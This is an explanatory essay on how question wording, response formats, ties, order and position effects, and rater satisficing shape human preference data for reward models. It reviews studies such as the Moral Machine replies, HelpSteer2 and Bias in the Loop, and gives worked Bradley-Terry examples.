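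Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who ran the Moral Machine, argued in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the third option had an unfair advantage because the first two contained the word "kill" and it did not. They said an equally valid description of the third option would have been to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study on half the questions. The second study also recruited its participants differently, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, but a small majority now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

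Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that users could set after making their 13 choices. There was one slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The 585,531 people who used them still favoured the young, humans over pets, larger groups, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality. The slider settings clearly contradicted the earlier choices only on social status, where people had spared high-status victims but set the slider to equality. However, the sliders have their own bias. Each one started at the preference estimated from the user's forced choices, so users who left it alone confirmed that estimate. Awad and colleagues tried to allow for this by separately analysing the sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern.

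For gender, the forced choice was misleading, because people save women when they must choose, but most would rather the car ignored gender. For age, the result depends on the method. About 80% chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's first study, while the slider users mostly favoured the young. A forced choice can show how people rank considerations when they have to use them, but not whether they want to use them.

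Raters who can only choose between two answers can't report that both are unacceptable. A rater who objects to two jokes about a religious minority has to pick the milder one, and the data look the same as if the rater had enjoyed both and slightly preferred that one. To record the objection, the developer has to ask separately whether each answer is acceptable.

### Scores and comparisons

A developer can have raters compare answers or score each answer on its own. If raters had fixed opinions about quality, the answer with the higher score would also win the comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of answers. One group of 13 raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the answers in each pair. The researchers combined three raters' judgments in each format, and the two formats gave different results for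 about 59% of the pairs.

Most of these mismatches involve a tie in one format. In 27.5% of pairs, the scores were equal but the comparison had a winner, and in 17.5% the scores differed but the comparison was a tie. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Ties in the scores are unsurprising, because most answers scored above 4 and human raters gave many of them a perfect 7.

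Disagreement between people probably explains much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth rater matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time in the comparison task, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, the two formats agreed about 63% of the time. Two sets of three raters doing the same task should agree more often than that, so the format may well matter, but the headline figure of 59% greatly exaggerates its effect.

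Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by giving both tasks to the same people. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic RLHF dataset in both formats at different times, with two students judging each pair. They deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

| Agreement on the winner | Same result | Same result, or one side had no preference |
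|---|---|---|
| One person, scores against comparisons | 60% | 88% |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 81% |
| Two people, both scoring | 54% | 86% |

People reversed themselves between formats on 12% of pairs. Their results matched exactly across formats barely more often than two different people's results matched within one format. On a measure that corrects for chance, however, people agreed with themselves more (0.50) than with each other (0.38 to 0.40). Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that comparisons produce more agreement than scores, although developers often prefer comparisons because they expect more agreement.

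The formats also seemed to cause trouble on different pairs. Only about a quarter of the pairs on which raters severely disagreed in one format were also a problem in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on how the task is set up than on the answers themselves. Even when they pooled the judgments from both formats, the most disputed pairs still had no clear label.

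This conclusion may be too strong, because nobody in the experiment repeated the same format, and people change their minds even when the task stays the same. When raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons in a later session, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Some of the differences between formats must therefore be ordinary inconsistency. To separate this inconsistency from the effect of the format, an experiment would need some raters to repeat a format and others to switch.

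Bansal and colleagues also found that whether people score answers or compare them can change which model looks better. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model, then had people judge the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers instead, the comparison-trained model lost its lead, with a gain of 4.3 points against 5.0 for the score-trained one.

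Comparing answers may draw attention to differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four AI judges. They took the answer a judge had liked less and rewrote it to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when comparing the two, but only about 9% of the time when scoring them separately. When two answers followed formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

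A scale that rarely separates answers will also rarely change their order, so part of this stability could come from coarse scoring. But when one answer broke the formatting instructions, judges who gave scores still detected the fault, even after the researchers made that answer sound confident. Judges who compared answers often missed it because of the confident tone. The judges were AI models and the instructions were checkable, so the experiment needs repeating with people.

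For now, developers should choose the format based on what they need to know. Comparisons suit small differences in style, which raters may not notice when they see each answer alone. Scores suit questions about whether an answer is good enough, which a comparison can't show. However, raters use scales differently, and the developer may have to correct for this later.

### Ties and "don't know"

Raters often choose a tie when they have the option. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight raters compared 96 pairs of conversations and called 39 equally good. An AI judge matched the raters' preference in 41 of the other 57 pairs (72%). If the raters had been forced to choose and had picked at random in the 39 ties, the same judge's agreement would have fallen to about 63%.

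The effect on training data depends on how the developer handles ties. Suppose 100 people judge a pair. Forty prefer A, which is longer, 20 prefer B, and 40 see no difference.

| Treatment of the 40 | Share for A | Score gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Half a vote for each answer | 60% | 0.4 |
| Left out of the data | 67% | 0.7 |
| No tie button, and all 40 pick the longer answer | 80% | 1.4 |

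The last row is the worst case, but it shows why removing the tie button is risky. People with no preference still have to pick a response, and if they pick by length or position, the reward model learns that habit as though it were a preference.

A finer scale collects more information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked raters to choose between "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". When raters repeated comparisons, they chose the same side again for 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. With just 75 repeats, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect. The paper then tested models only on the "much better" choices.

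A rater who calls two answers equally good has judged them, but one who answers "don't know", for example because the answers discuss an unfamiliar drug, has not. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some say it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Others say that having no opinion is a legitimate answer and that forcing people to give an opinion makes the data worse.

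Eckman and colleagues describe a labelling experiment in which half the raters had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% used it, and the distribution of labels didn't change. In another project, raters marked labels as uncertain more often for some types of text than others, and the trained model performed poorly on those same types. So the option seems to do little harm and can help developers find difficult material. But the rate of use may differ on harder tasks. Most people can form a view on whether a text is offensive, whereas few know whether a dose of a drug is safe, so a low rate of "don't know" answers to questions about doses would be more worrying than a high one.

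If a developer uses a single "skip" button for ties, pairs the rater doesn't understand, and pairs where both answers are unacceptable, nobody can tell them apart afterwards. These cases need different treatment. Ties can count as half votes, pairs the rater doesn't understand should go to an expert, and two unacceptable answers should both be marked unacceptable.

### When raters read the same word differently

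Vague criteria cause errors that are harder to detect. If half the raters take "helpful" to mean accurate and half take it to mean kind, each rater may apply one meaning carefully and give the same answers a week later. The developer sees only that people disagree about blunt answers, and may conclude that tastes differ. A majority vote would show which meaning is more common among the raters, not which answer is more helpful.

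Comparing levels of agreement can help locate the problem. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports how much people agreed on ten questions about social media comments. Agreement was 0.81 for "respect" but only 0.54 for "status", where 1 is perfect agreement. Nine language models also agreed less on "status" (0.73) than on "respect" (0.87), so "status" itself may be vague. Low agreement only suggests that a criterion is vague, though, because raters who interpret it the same way can still disagree about hard cases.

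Survey researchers find out what raters think a word means by holding *cognitive interviews* with a few of them. The respondent thinks aloud while answering, and the interviewer asks follow-up questions, called probes. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire about happy accidents, gives examples of probes, such as "What does 'intriguing' mean to you?" and a question about why someone answered two similar items differently. For preference data, an interviewer could ask what made the chosen answer more helpful, and whether it would still be more helpful if it contained a mistake.

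Interviewing even a few people can reveal problems with a survey's wording. *PREVis* (2024), a questionnaire about how readable charts are, dropped 11 items after interviews with 11 people and replaced the word "cluttered" with two clearer ones, "crowded" and "messy". *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) interviewed nine people and found that some ignored the survey's definition of fairness and used their own, so parts of the survey were rewritten and two questions were added. An AI developer who gives raters a definition of "harmful" should expect some of them to use their own instead.

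Interviews with ten people can't show how common a reading is. For that, researchers look for *differential item functioning*. In a test or survey, an item has this fault if people from two groups answer it differently even though they are equal in whatever it should measure. In rating work, the developer wants to measure the answers, so the equivalent question is whether two groups of raters judge certain answers differently after allowing for how strict each rater is in general. One way to write this is

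$$\log \frac{P(\text{“harmful”})}{1 - P(\text{“harmful”})} = h_j - s_i + d_{gk}$$

where $h_j$ is how harmful answer $j$ is, $s_i$ is how strict a standard of proof rater $i$ has before calling something harmful, and $d_{gk}$ is an extra amount for group $g$ on answers of type $k$. The developer fits the model with and without $d$ and checks whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would. For instance, older and younger raters might agree about insults, while $d$ is 1 for older raters on answers about drugs. If a younger rater would call such an answer harmful 50% of the time, an otherwise identical older rater would do so 73% of the time.

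Researchers have found such differences in hate speech data. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports a related test of whether a set of questions works the same way in different groups, in which answer patterns differed with raters' age and personality.

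These tests can't show why groups differ. Raters who see more hate in comments about their own group may be using a broader definition, or they may recognise insults that others miss. If their definition is broader, the developer should clarify the question, but if they recognise more insults, a correction would remove the knowledge they bring. The tests also miss differing interpretations of the question that aren't linked to a recorded group. To find these, a developer can ask raters at the end what they took "helpful" to mean and use the replies to form the groups. If every rater misreads the question in the same way, comparing them won't reveal it, and the developer has to rely on interviews.

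Another approach is to replace one question about a broad term with several narrower questions. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes a method that does this for hate speech and combines the answers into a score. People have less room to disagree about what "insult" means than about what "hate speech" means. But someone still has to choose the components, and a developer who splits "helpful" into accuracy, clarity and warmth has to decide how much each should count.

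### Testing the question before using it

Survey organisations can spend months on drafting and testing a questionnaire. A developer can do a shorter version in four steps.

1. **Define the terms on the screen.** Survey respondents rarely click on links to definitions, especially when they think that they already know the word. The definition should therefore be part of the question, as in "Which answer is more helpful, meaning that it would do more to solve the person's problem?" Examples need care. When they include only common cases, people tend to overlook the rare ones.
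2. **Interview a few raters as they work.** The developer rewrites whatever they misread and interviews some new people about the new version.
3. **Run a pilot.** With a few dozen raters, the developer can check how long each judgment takes and how often people choose "tie" or "don't know".
4. **Assign different wordings at random.** Survey researchers call this a *split ballot*. Each rater sees one version throughout, and both groups judge the same pairs, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording.

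A split ballot needs more raters than one might expect. If the 400 raters in the running example make 50 judgments each, 200 raters see each wording and make 10,000 judgments. With the earlier design effect of 3.45, those 10,000 are equivalent to about 2,900 independent judgments, and the difference between the two wordings' results has a margin of error of 2.6 points. With only 20 raters per wording, the margin would be about 8 points. A pilot of that size would more often than not miss a difference as large as the 7.4 points between the highest and lowest rates of offensive language in the tweet experiment.

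A split ballot can show how much the wording affects the judgments, but not which wording is right. If 52% of raters prefer the longer answer under one wording and 59% under another, the choice of wording shifts the result by seven points, which is more than the margin of error usually reported for a study this size. A difference of zero doesn't prove that the question works either, because raters may misread both versions in the same way.

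If the target is a property that an expert can check, such as accuracy, the developer can choose between wordings by including pairs with known answers and comparing how often raters are correct under each wording. For matters of opinion, which have no known answers, the best guide is how the data will be used. For example, a company deciding whether its chatbot should consider a user's age at all needs to offer the option of ignoring age, but if it has already decided to consider age, it needs to ask how much weight age should get.

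When neither wording is clearly better, Kern and colleagues suggest using several versions of the task in the same dataset. This would produce a figure between 52% and 59%, which is not necessarily closer to the truth than either. But it keeps one arbitrary layout from determining all the labels. If the developer also records which version each rater saw, anyone using the data can check whether a conclusion holds under every version.

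## Order effects and what randomization fixes

Every version of a rating task presents things in some order, and an *order effect* is a change in raters' judgments caused by that order alone. Order effects can come from which of the two answers appears first on the screen, which question comes first when the developer asks several about an item, and where the item falls in the rater's session. Randomization deals well with the order of the answers, but less well with the order of the questions and the item's place in the session.

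### The order of the questions

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) had 1,007 raters label 20 tweets. One version of the task asked about hate speech first, and another asked about offensive language first. Kern and colleagues report that raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

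Order may not explain the whole gap, because the second question depended on the answer to the first. According to slides on the experiment by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, raters who were first asked about offensive language saw the hate speech question only if they said yes, so they could not label a tweet as hate speech unless they also found it offensive. Raters who were first asked about hate speech saw the offensive language question only if they said no.

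In both versions, one answer let the rater skip a question. Survey respondents sometimes learn to give such answers to save time, which researchers call *motivated misreporting*. A rater in a hurry would say yes to hate speech in one version and no to offensive language in the other, and both answers widen the gap. The figures fit this explanation. Raters gave neither label to 18% of tweets when asked about hate speech first, but to 27% when asked about offensive language first. When Kern and colleagues always asked both questions, on a larger set of tweets, the gap was only 1.4 points.

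Question order can also make raters look more consistent than they are. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two chatbot answers for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which they preferred. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Part of this comes from averaging several raters and leaving out outliers, but someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 may also prefer the first to be consistent. Scores and comparisons agreed much less when Bansal and colleagues collected them from different people.

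Randomizing question order, like mixing several wordings, only averages the results across versions. When one question matters most, it is better to ask it first, before the others can influence the rater, and then to ask the rest regardless of the answer.

### The items that came before

An item can change how a rater judges the next one, and raters also change as they work. These two effects show up differently in the data, and both are easiest to see when items come in random order.

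| Effect | What happens | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | After a vicious tweet, a rude one seems mild | A label tends to differ from the one before it |
| Assimilation | The previous judgment pulls the next one toward it | A label tends to resemble the one before it |
| Learning | The rater gets better at the task | Accuracy on items with known answers rises during the session |
| Fatigue | The rater gets tired or bored | Accuracy falls, and shortcuts and "don't know" answers become more common |

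The 2022 experiment showed a contrast effect. Raters called a middle group of tweets hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) looked at whether each label predicted the same rater's next label in three crowdsourced datasets, and found effects in both directions.

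Checks of this kind can mislead because a strict rater gives strict labels throughout, so neighbouring labels are correlated even if order has no effect. In the 2022 experiment, differences between raters explained 3% of the variation in labels, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.03 between neighbours. An analyst can allow for this by comparing the correlation between neighbouring labels with the correlation between labels ten items apart. The rater's strictness contributes to both, but contrast and assimilation should mostly affect neighbours.

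### Expertise and reflection

Years of studying a subject may not protect experts from order effects. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups when they judged moral dilemmas. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies confirmed the finding.

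One of those studies was their own follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one dilemma, someone can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can push a hiker into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

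Flipping the switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average rating for pushing the hiker changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. This assimilation is mostly in one direction, with the milder case moving toward the harsher one. As a result, the share of participants who rated the two actions the same was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first.

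The philosophers' order effects were about as large as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign of smaller effects among specialists in ethics, or among philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on these dilemmas. They made half the participants wait 15 seconds and asked them to consider other versions of each case. These participants took about twice as long to respond, but order affected them just as much. The evidence that order affects belief in general principles is weaker. In 2012, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later endorsed a well-known principle about harming one person to save others, but the follow-up did not replicate this.

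A developer who hires experts and tells them to take their time should therefore still expect order effects, at least on moral questions. Randomizing the order of the dilemmas would give the switch case an average of about 3.7. The 3.2 is a better estimate of what people think of the case on its own, which is how a chatbot user would usually raise it. That estimate also costs more to get, because each rater can supply only one judgment uninfluenced by earlier cases.

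### The order of the two answers

Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of the difference came from tasks where they thought one answer was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may favour the answer they read last, and that stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. If the developer assigns positions at random, stronger models will write more of the second answers only by chance.

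Studies with better controls have found little position bias in people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a dataset of 27,734 comparisons with randomly ordered answers, in which people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model answers in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped and found that people's choices were over 90% consistent on average. Swapping the answers is a useful second check because an even split overall can hide opposite biases in different raters.

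AI judges can have a much stronger order bias, and they don't all favor the same position. In the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer more than 60% of the time. When the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared answers in both orders, they chose the first answer shown both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what randomization does about a position effect. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.4, and coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's score. This position effect is strong, since the difference in *HelpSteer2-Preference* corresponds to only about 0.13.

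| Order | Gap in A's favour | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A always first | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 71.1% |
| A always second | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Random order | | 59.3% |

If A always came first, a reward model would learn a gap of 0.9, more than twice the true one. With random order it would learn 0.38, which is slightly too low because the formula's curve flattens away from 50%, so coming first raises A's share by 11.2 points while coming second lowers it by 12.4. This bias toward 50% grows with the position effect. If coming first added 1.5, A would win 56.0% of the time in random order, and the reward model would learn a gap of 0.24.

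The developer should draw the order separately for each rater. If all four raters on a pair see the same order, A's expected share is either 71.1% or 47.5%, and adding more raters who see that order won't change that. Separate draws still leave some extra noise, about 6% of the variance of a single vote in this example. Showing A first to exactly two of the four raters removes this noise.

### Estimating the position effect

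A developer who has recorded the positions can also estimate the effect, by adding a term $b$ for the advantage of coming first:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + b))}$$

In the example, A's win rates of 71.1% and 47.5% correspond to gaps of 0.9 and −0.1. Half their sum is 0.4, the true difference in quality, and half their difference is 0.5, the position effect. This only works if the data contain both orders. If A always came first, the developer would know that the quality difference and the position effect add up to 0.9, but not how much each contributes. After fitting, the developer drops $b$ and keeps the scores.

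Model rankings can include $b$ with little change. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, showed programmers two code completions, one above the other in random order, and recorded which model was on top. Adding one constant to their Bradley-Terry fit would estimate $b$. *RSI Arena* (2026) already uses terms of the same form to adjust for differences in answer style. A developer who asks several questions may need a separate $b$ for each, because the order effect in *PRIMEAPE* was about three times as strong when judges compared relevance as when they compared how natural the text sounded.

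*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) instead keeps only the Copilot Arena votes for the second completion, because some users may accept the first without looking at the other. This works if that is the only problem, since the remaining votes come from people who compared the two. But if position influences everyone's judgment, as in the example, the method introduces a new bias, and A would get 62.2% of the remaining votes instead of the true 59.9%. The position term avoids this bias and uses all the votes.

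### What shuffling leaves behind

Giving each rater a different random order of items turns most contrast and assimilation into noise. A rude tweet follows a vicious one for some raters and a friendly one for others, so the effects partly cancel out. Eckman and colleagues point out that shuffling prevents any one order from affecting all raters in the same way, but doesn't remove order effects.

Fatigue still affects ratings when items are shuffled, because some items must come late in the session. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which raters became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as they labelled more of them. The decline was small but statistically significant. Suppose raters flag 30% of tweets at the start of a session, and the rate falls steadily to 20% by the end. The average is 25% whatever order the tweets are in. Shuffling gives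 every tweet the same chance of coming late, which keeps comparisons between tweets fair, but the overall rate is still five percentage points lower than at the start.

Whether those five points are an error depends on the cause. The early labels are better if raters get tired, but the late ones are better if raters flag too much at first and then learn what to flag. The 2024 study was not designed to distinguish these explanations. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason that models did worse when tested on offensive-language labels from the second half of a session. A developer can check for fatigue or learning by scattering items with known answers through the session. If accuracy on these items falls, shorter sessions should help, and if it rises, the developer can treat the first items as practice and discard their labels.

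Shuffling also conflicts with *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the next items to label by how much they would help the model, often picking those the model classifies with the least confidence. This can save a lot of labelling, but it makes the order depend on the items' content. If the algorithm picks a series of vicious tweets and then some borderline ones, the borderline ones could look harmless to annotators by contrast, and the model would learn from the resulting labels.

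Leaderboards also choose which models to pair partly based on earlier votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Bradley-Terry fit remains valid because the choice depends only on votes already observed. That argument covers which pairs people see, but not cases where seeing one pair changes how the same person votes on the next.

Beck recommends weighing the bias that a non-random order may cause against the savings from active learning, but Eckman and colleagues knew of no research that considered both. One compromise is to let the algorithm choose a few hundred items at a time, add some items drawn at random, and shuffle the whole batch separately for each rater. If raters label the random items differently in these batches than in ordinary sessions, the algorithm's choices are probably affecting the labels.

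## Detecting raters who answer with little effort

Shuffling gives every item the same chance of reaching a tired rater, but it doesn't make raters read the items. Comparing two long answers about a drug interaction can take several minutes. A rater who satisfices, or settles for a judgment that will pass, can click on the longer answer in a second and usually earn the same pay.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick, who developed the theory for surveys, distinguishes two degrees of satisficing. In weak satisficing, people still search their memory and weigh what they find, but incompletely or with a bias toward one option. In strong satisficing, they skip both steps and pick an answer that looks reasonable. According to the theory, people satisfice more as the task gets harder, and less as their ability and motivation increase. The same rater's effort can therefore vary from task to task. For example,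 a rater who writes software may compare two programs carefully and then guess about two answers on tax law.

Most of the signs that survey researchers look for have a counterpart in preference data, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Shortcut | In a survey | In preference data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Finishing a page faster than anyone could read it | Voting seconds after two long answers appear | One answer is obviously bad |
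| Repeating one option | Ticking the same column for every question in a grid | Scoring every answer 6 out of 7 | The answers are about equally good |
| Agreeing by default | Saying yes to any statement | Accepting whatever label an AI has filled in | The label is right |
| Taking the first acceptable option | Picking the first reasonable item in a list | Choosing the first answer without reading the second | The first answer is better |
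| Judging by appearance | Rarely possible, because the options are short | Choosing the longer or better-formatted answer | The longer answer is more complete |

### Length and formatting in public votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's public arena, by adding terms for formatting, length and language to the Bradley-Terry formula. With all these features included, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning (52.6% of votes if the two were otherwise equal), and one that was one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds (52.0%). An answer's position made no difference to its odds.

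These effects are small for a single vote but can change a ranking substantially. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because a longer answer may be more complete, and adjusting for length can then remove real differences in quality. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted rankings measured capability better.

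Some voters do seem to go by appearance. Bold text mattered much less in conversations where users had exchanged several messages before voting, while the variety of an answer's vocabulary, which people notice only by reading, still mattered about as much. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have differed in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), which presents the arena, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and that a model's speed may also influence them.

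The preference for length also varies between datasets. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A developer could measure how much of a preference for length is a shortcut by padding one answer in some pairs with sentences that add nothing, since completeness can't explain why padding wins votes. Even a mild shortcut is worth measuring because training can exaggerate it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a model whose answers grew far longer, probably because its reward model had learned from data that favoured length.

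### Suggestions that are easier to accept than to correct

Arena votes have no right answers, so they can't show how much accuracy raters lose by saving effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task that does have right answers. Developers often have an AI fill in labels and ask people to check them. This is faster than labelling from scratch, but accepting a label takes less effort than correcting it.

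The experiment had 2,784 crowdworkers look at ten tables from company reports. With each table they read a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and said whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted errors in some of them. They also varied three things at random:

- Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they called a suggestion wrong.
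- Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and the others saw three right ones.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

Beck and colleagues scored the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Having to type a value made participants more reluctant to object, so they accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' traits. The same reluctance would have lowered accuracy if a larger share of the suggestions had been wrong.

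Even when raters who see suggested labels are as accurate as raters who label from scratch, their errors can be worse for training. Raters who label from scratch make scattered mistakes, but those who accept a wrong suggestion all make the same one, and their agreement makes the data look reliable. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones it flags, so that raters don't create extra work for themselves by objecting. When collecting preference data, a developer who shows raters an AI judge's verdict should have them record their own choice first.

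Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but more than half of the participants had not taken the attitude survey. Nobody worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt.

Lack of knowledge did more damage than lack of effort. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules explained in the tutorial. A review of research on AI advice, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found a similar pattern. Of nine studies in which people relied too much on the advice, five used crowdworkers who had no stake in the task and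 no knowledge of it. The four studies that found no overreliance all gave experts tasks from their own field. Those experts had both more ability and more motivation, so we can't tell from this comparison which one made the difference.

### Items with known answers

Developers catch raters who aren't trying by mixing in items whose answers the developers already know. Suppose 20 of the 400 raters in the running example click at random, and so get half of these items right, while the other 380 get 90% right.

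| Known-answer items per rater | Pass mark | Random clickers caught | Careful raters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 19 of 20 | 27 of 380 |
| 20 | 15 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 380 |

With ten items, most of the raters the developer flags are careful ones flagged by chance. Using twenty items largely solves this, but takes up 40% of each rater's 50 judgments.

The test pairs must also prevent raters from scoring well by using a shortcut. If the longer answer is right in nine of ten pairs, a rater who always picks the longer answer will score 90% and look careful. The developer should make the shorter answer right in half the pairs, the second answer right in half, and the plainer answer right in half. Then a rater who relies on only one of these cues will score 50%.

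A badly chosen item mostly flags honest people. In the emissions experiment, only 21% judged one table correctly, because this required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for spotting AI agents on 211 people they met in person, and more than 16% of them failed some of the tests. Developers can likewise try known-answer items on people they know to be working carefully.

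Raters may pass tests with known answers by recognising repeated items or telling each other the answers, or they may work hard on the entry test and relax afterwards. In their course, Eckman and colleagues recommend both an entry test and monitoring agreement between raters during the work. Monitoring can catch people who relax later, but not a shortcut that most raters share, because those raters agree with each other. Known answers are also scarce where developers most need human judgment. For example, a developer can use them to test whether raters notice a false claim about a drug, but not whether they thought hard about which answer was kinder.

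### Instructions and repeated pairs

An *instructed-response item* tells the rater what to click, as in "To show that you are reading, choose answer B". Writing one doesn't require an expert, and it works even when the ratings are a matter of taste. But with two buttons, a random clicker passes half the time. Requiring raters to pass three such items catches 87.5% of random clickers, but if careful raters slip on 3% of these items, about 9% of them will fail at least one.

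Passing an attention check shows only that the rater read its instruction. Experienced raters can learn to scan for the instruction and then go back to skimming, and software can do the same. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, such checks worked when the main worry was human error, but language models can reliably follow complex instructions.

The developer can also show a pair twice, some time apart, with the positions swapped. This catches raters who always click the first answer, because they contradict themselves every time, but it misses those who always pick the longer answer, which is one of the most worrying shortcuts. It also raises many false alarms. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same answer again only 68% of the time, and random clicking would give 50%. With a handful of repeats per rater, a developer can't tell a typical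 rater from a random clicker, and people who read carefully but have no opinion will fail too. Repeats are more useful on pairs where one answer is plainly better.

### Time and other process data

Survey researchers use the term *paradata* for records of how people answered. These include the time spent on each screen, changes to answers and, with suitable software, scrolling and pasting. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 200 words each take 100 seconds to read, so a rater who votes after eight seconds hasn't read both in full. But the rater may not have needed to if one answer was in the wrong language.

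Above such a minimum, response time is a weak indicator of quality. In the emissions experiment, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), although slower groups did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other traits. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, so a cutoff based on the early tables would flag people who had got used to the task.

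Response times from different tasks aren't comparable either. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal documents designed to have three levels of quality. Comparing two documents took the lawyers less than half as long as scoring them against a list of criteria, and the comparisons matched the intended quality order more often (67% of judgments against 54%).

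Raters who know about a minimum time can leave the page open while they do something else. A scrolling check is harder to pass by accident because it records whether the end of the second answer ever appeared on the screen, but it can't distinguish fast scrolling from fast reading.

People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response time to estimate how strong each preference is, rather than treating speed as a sign of little effort.

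1. They group the comparisons by rater, because some people read faster than others.
2. They sort each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. They train the reward model to give the faster choices larger score gaps.

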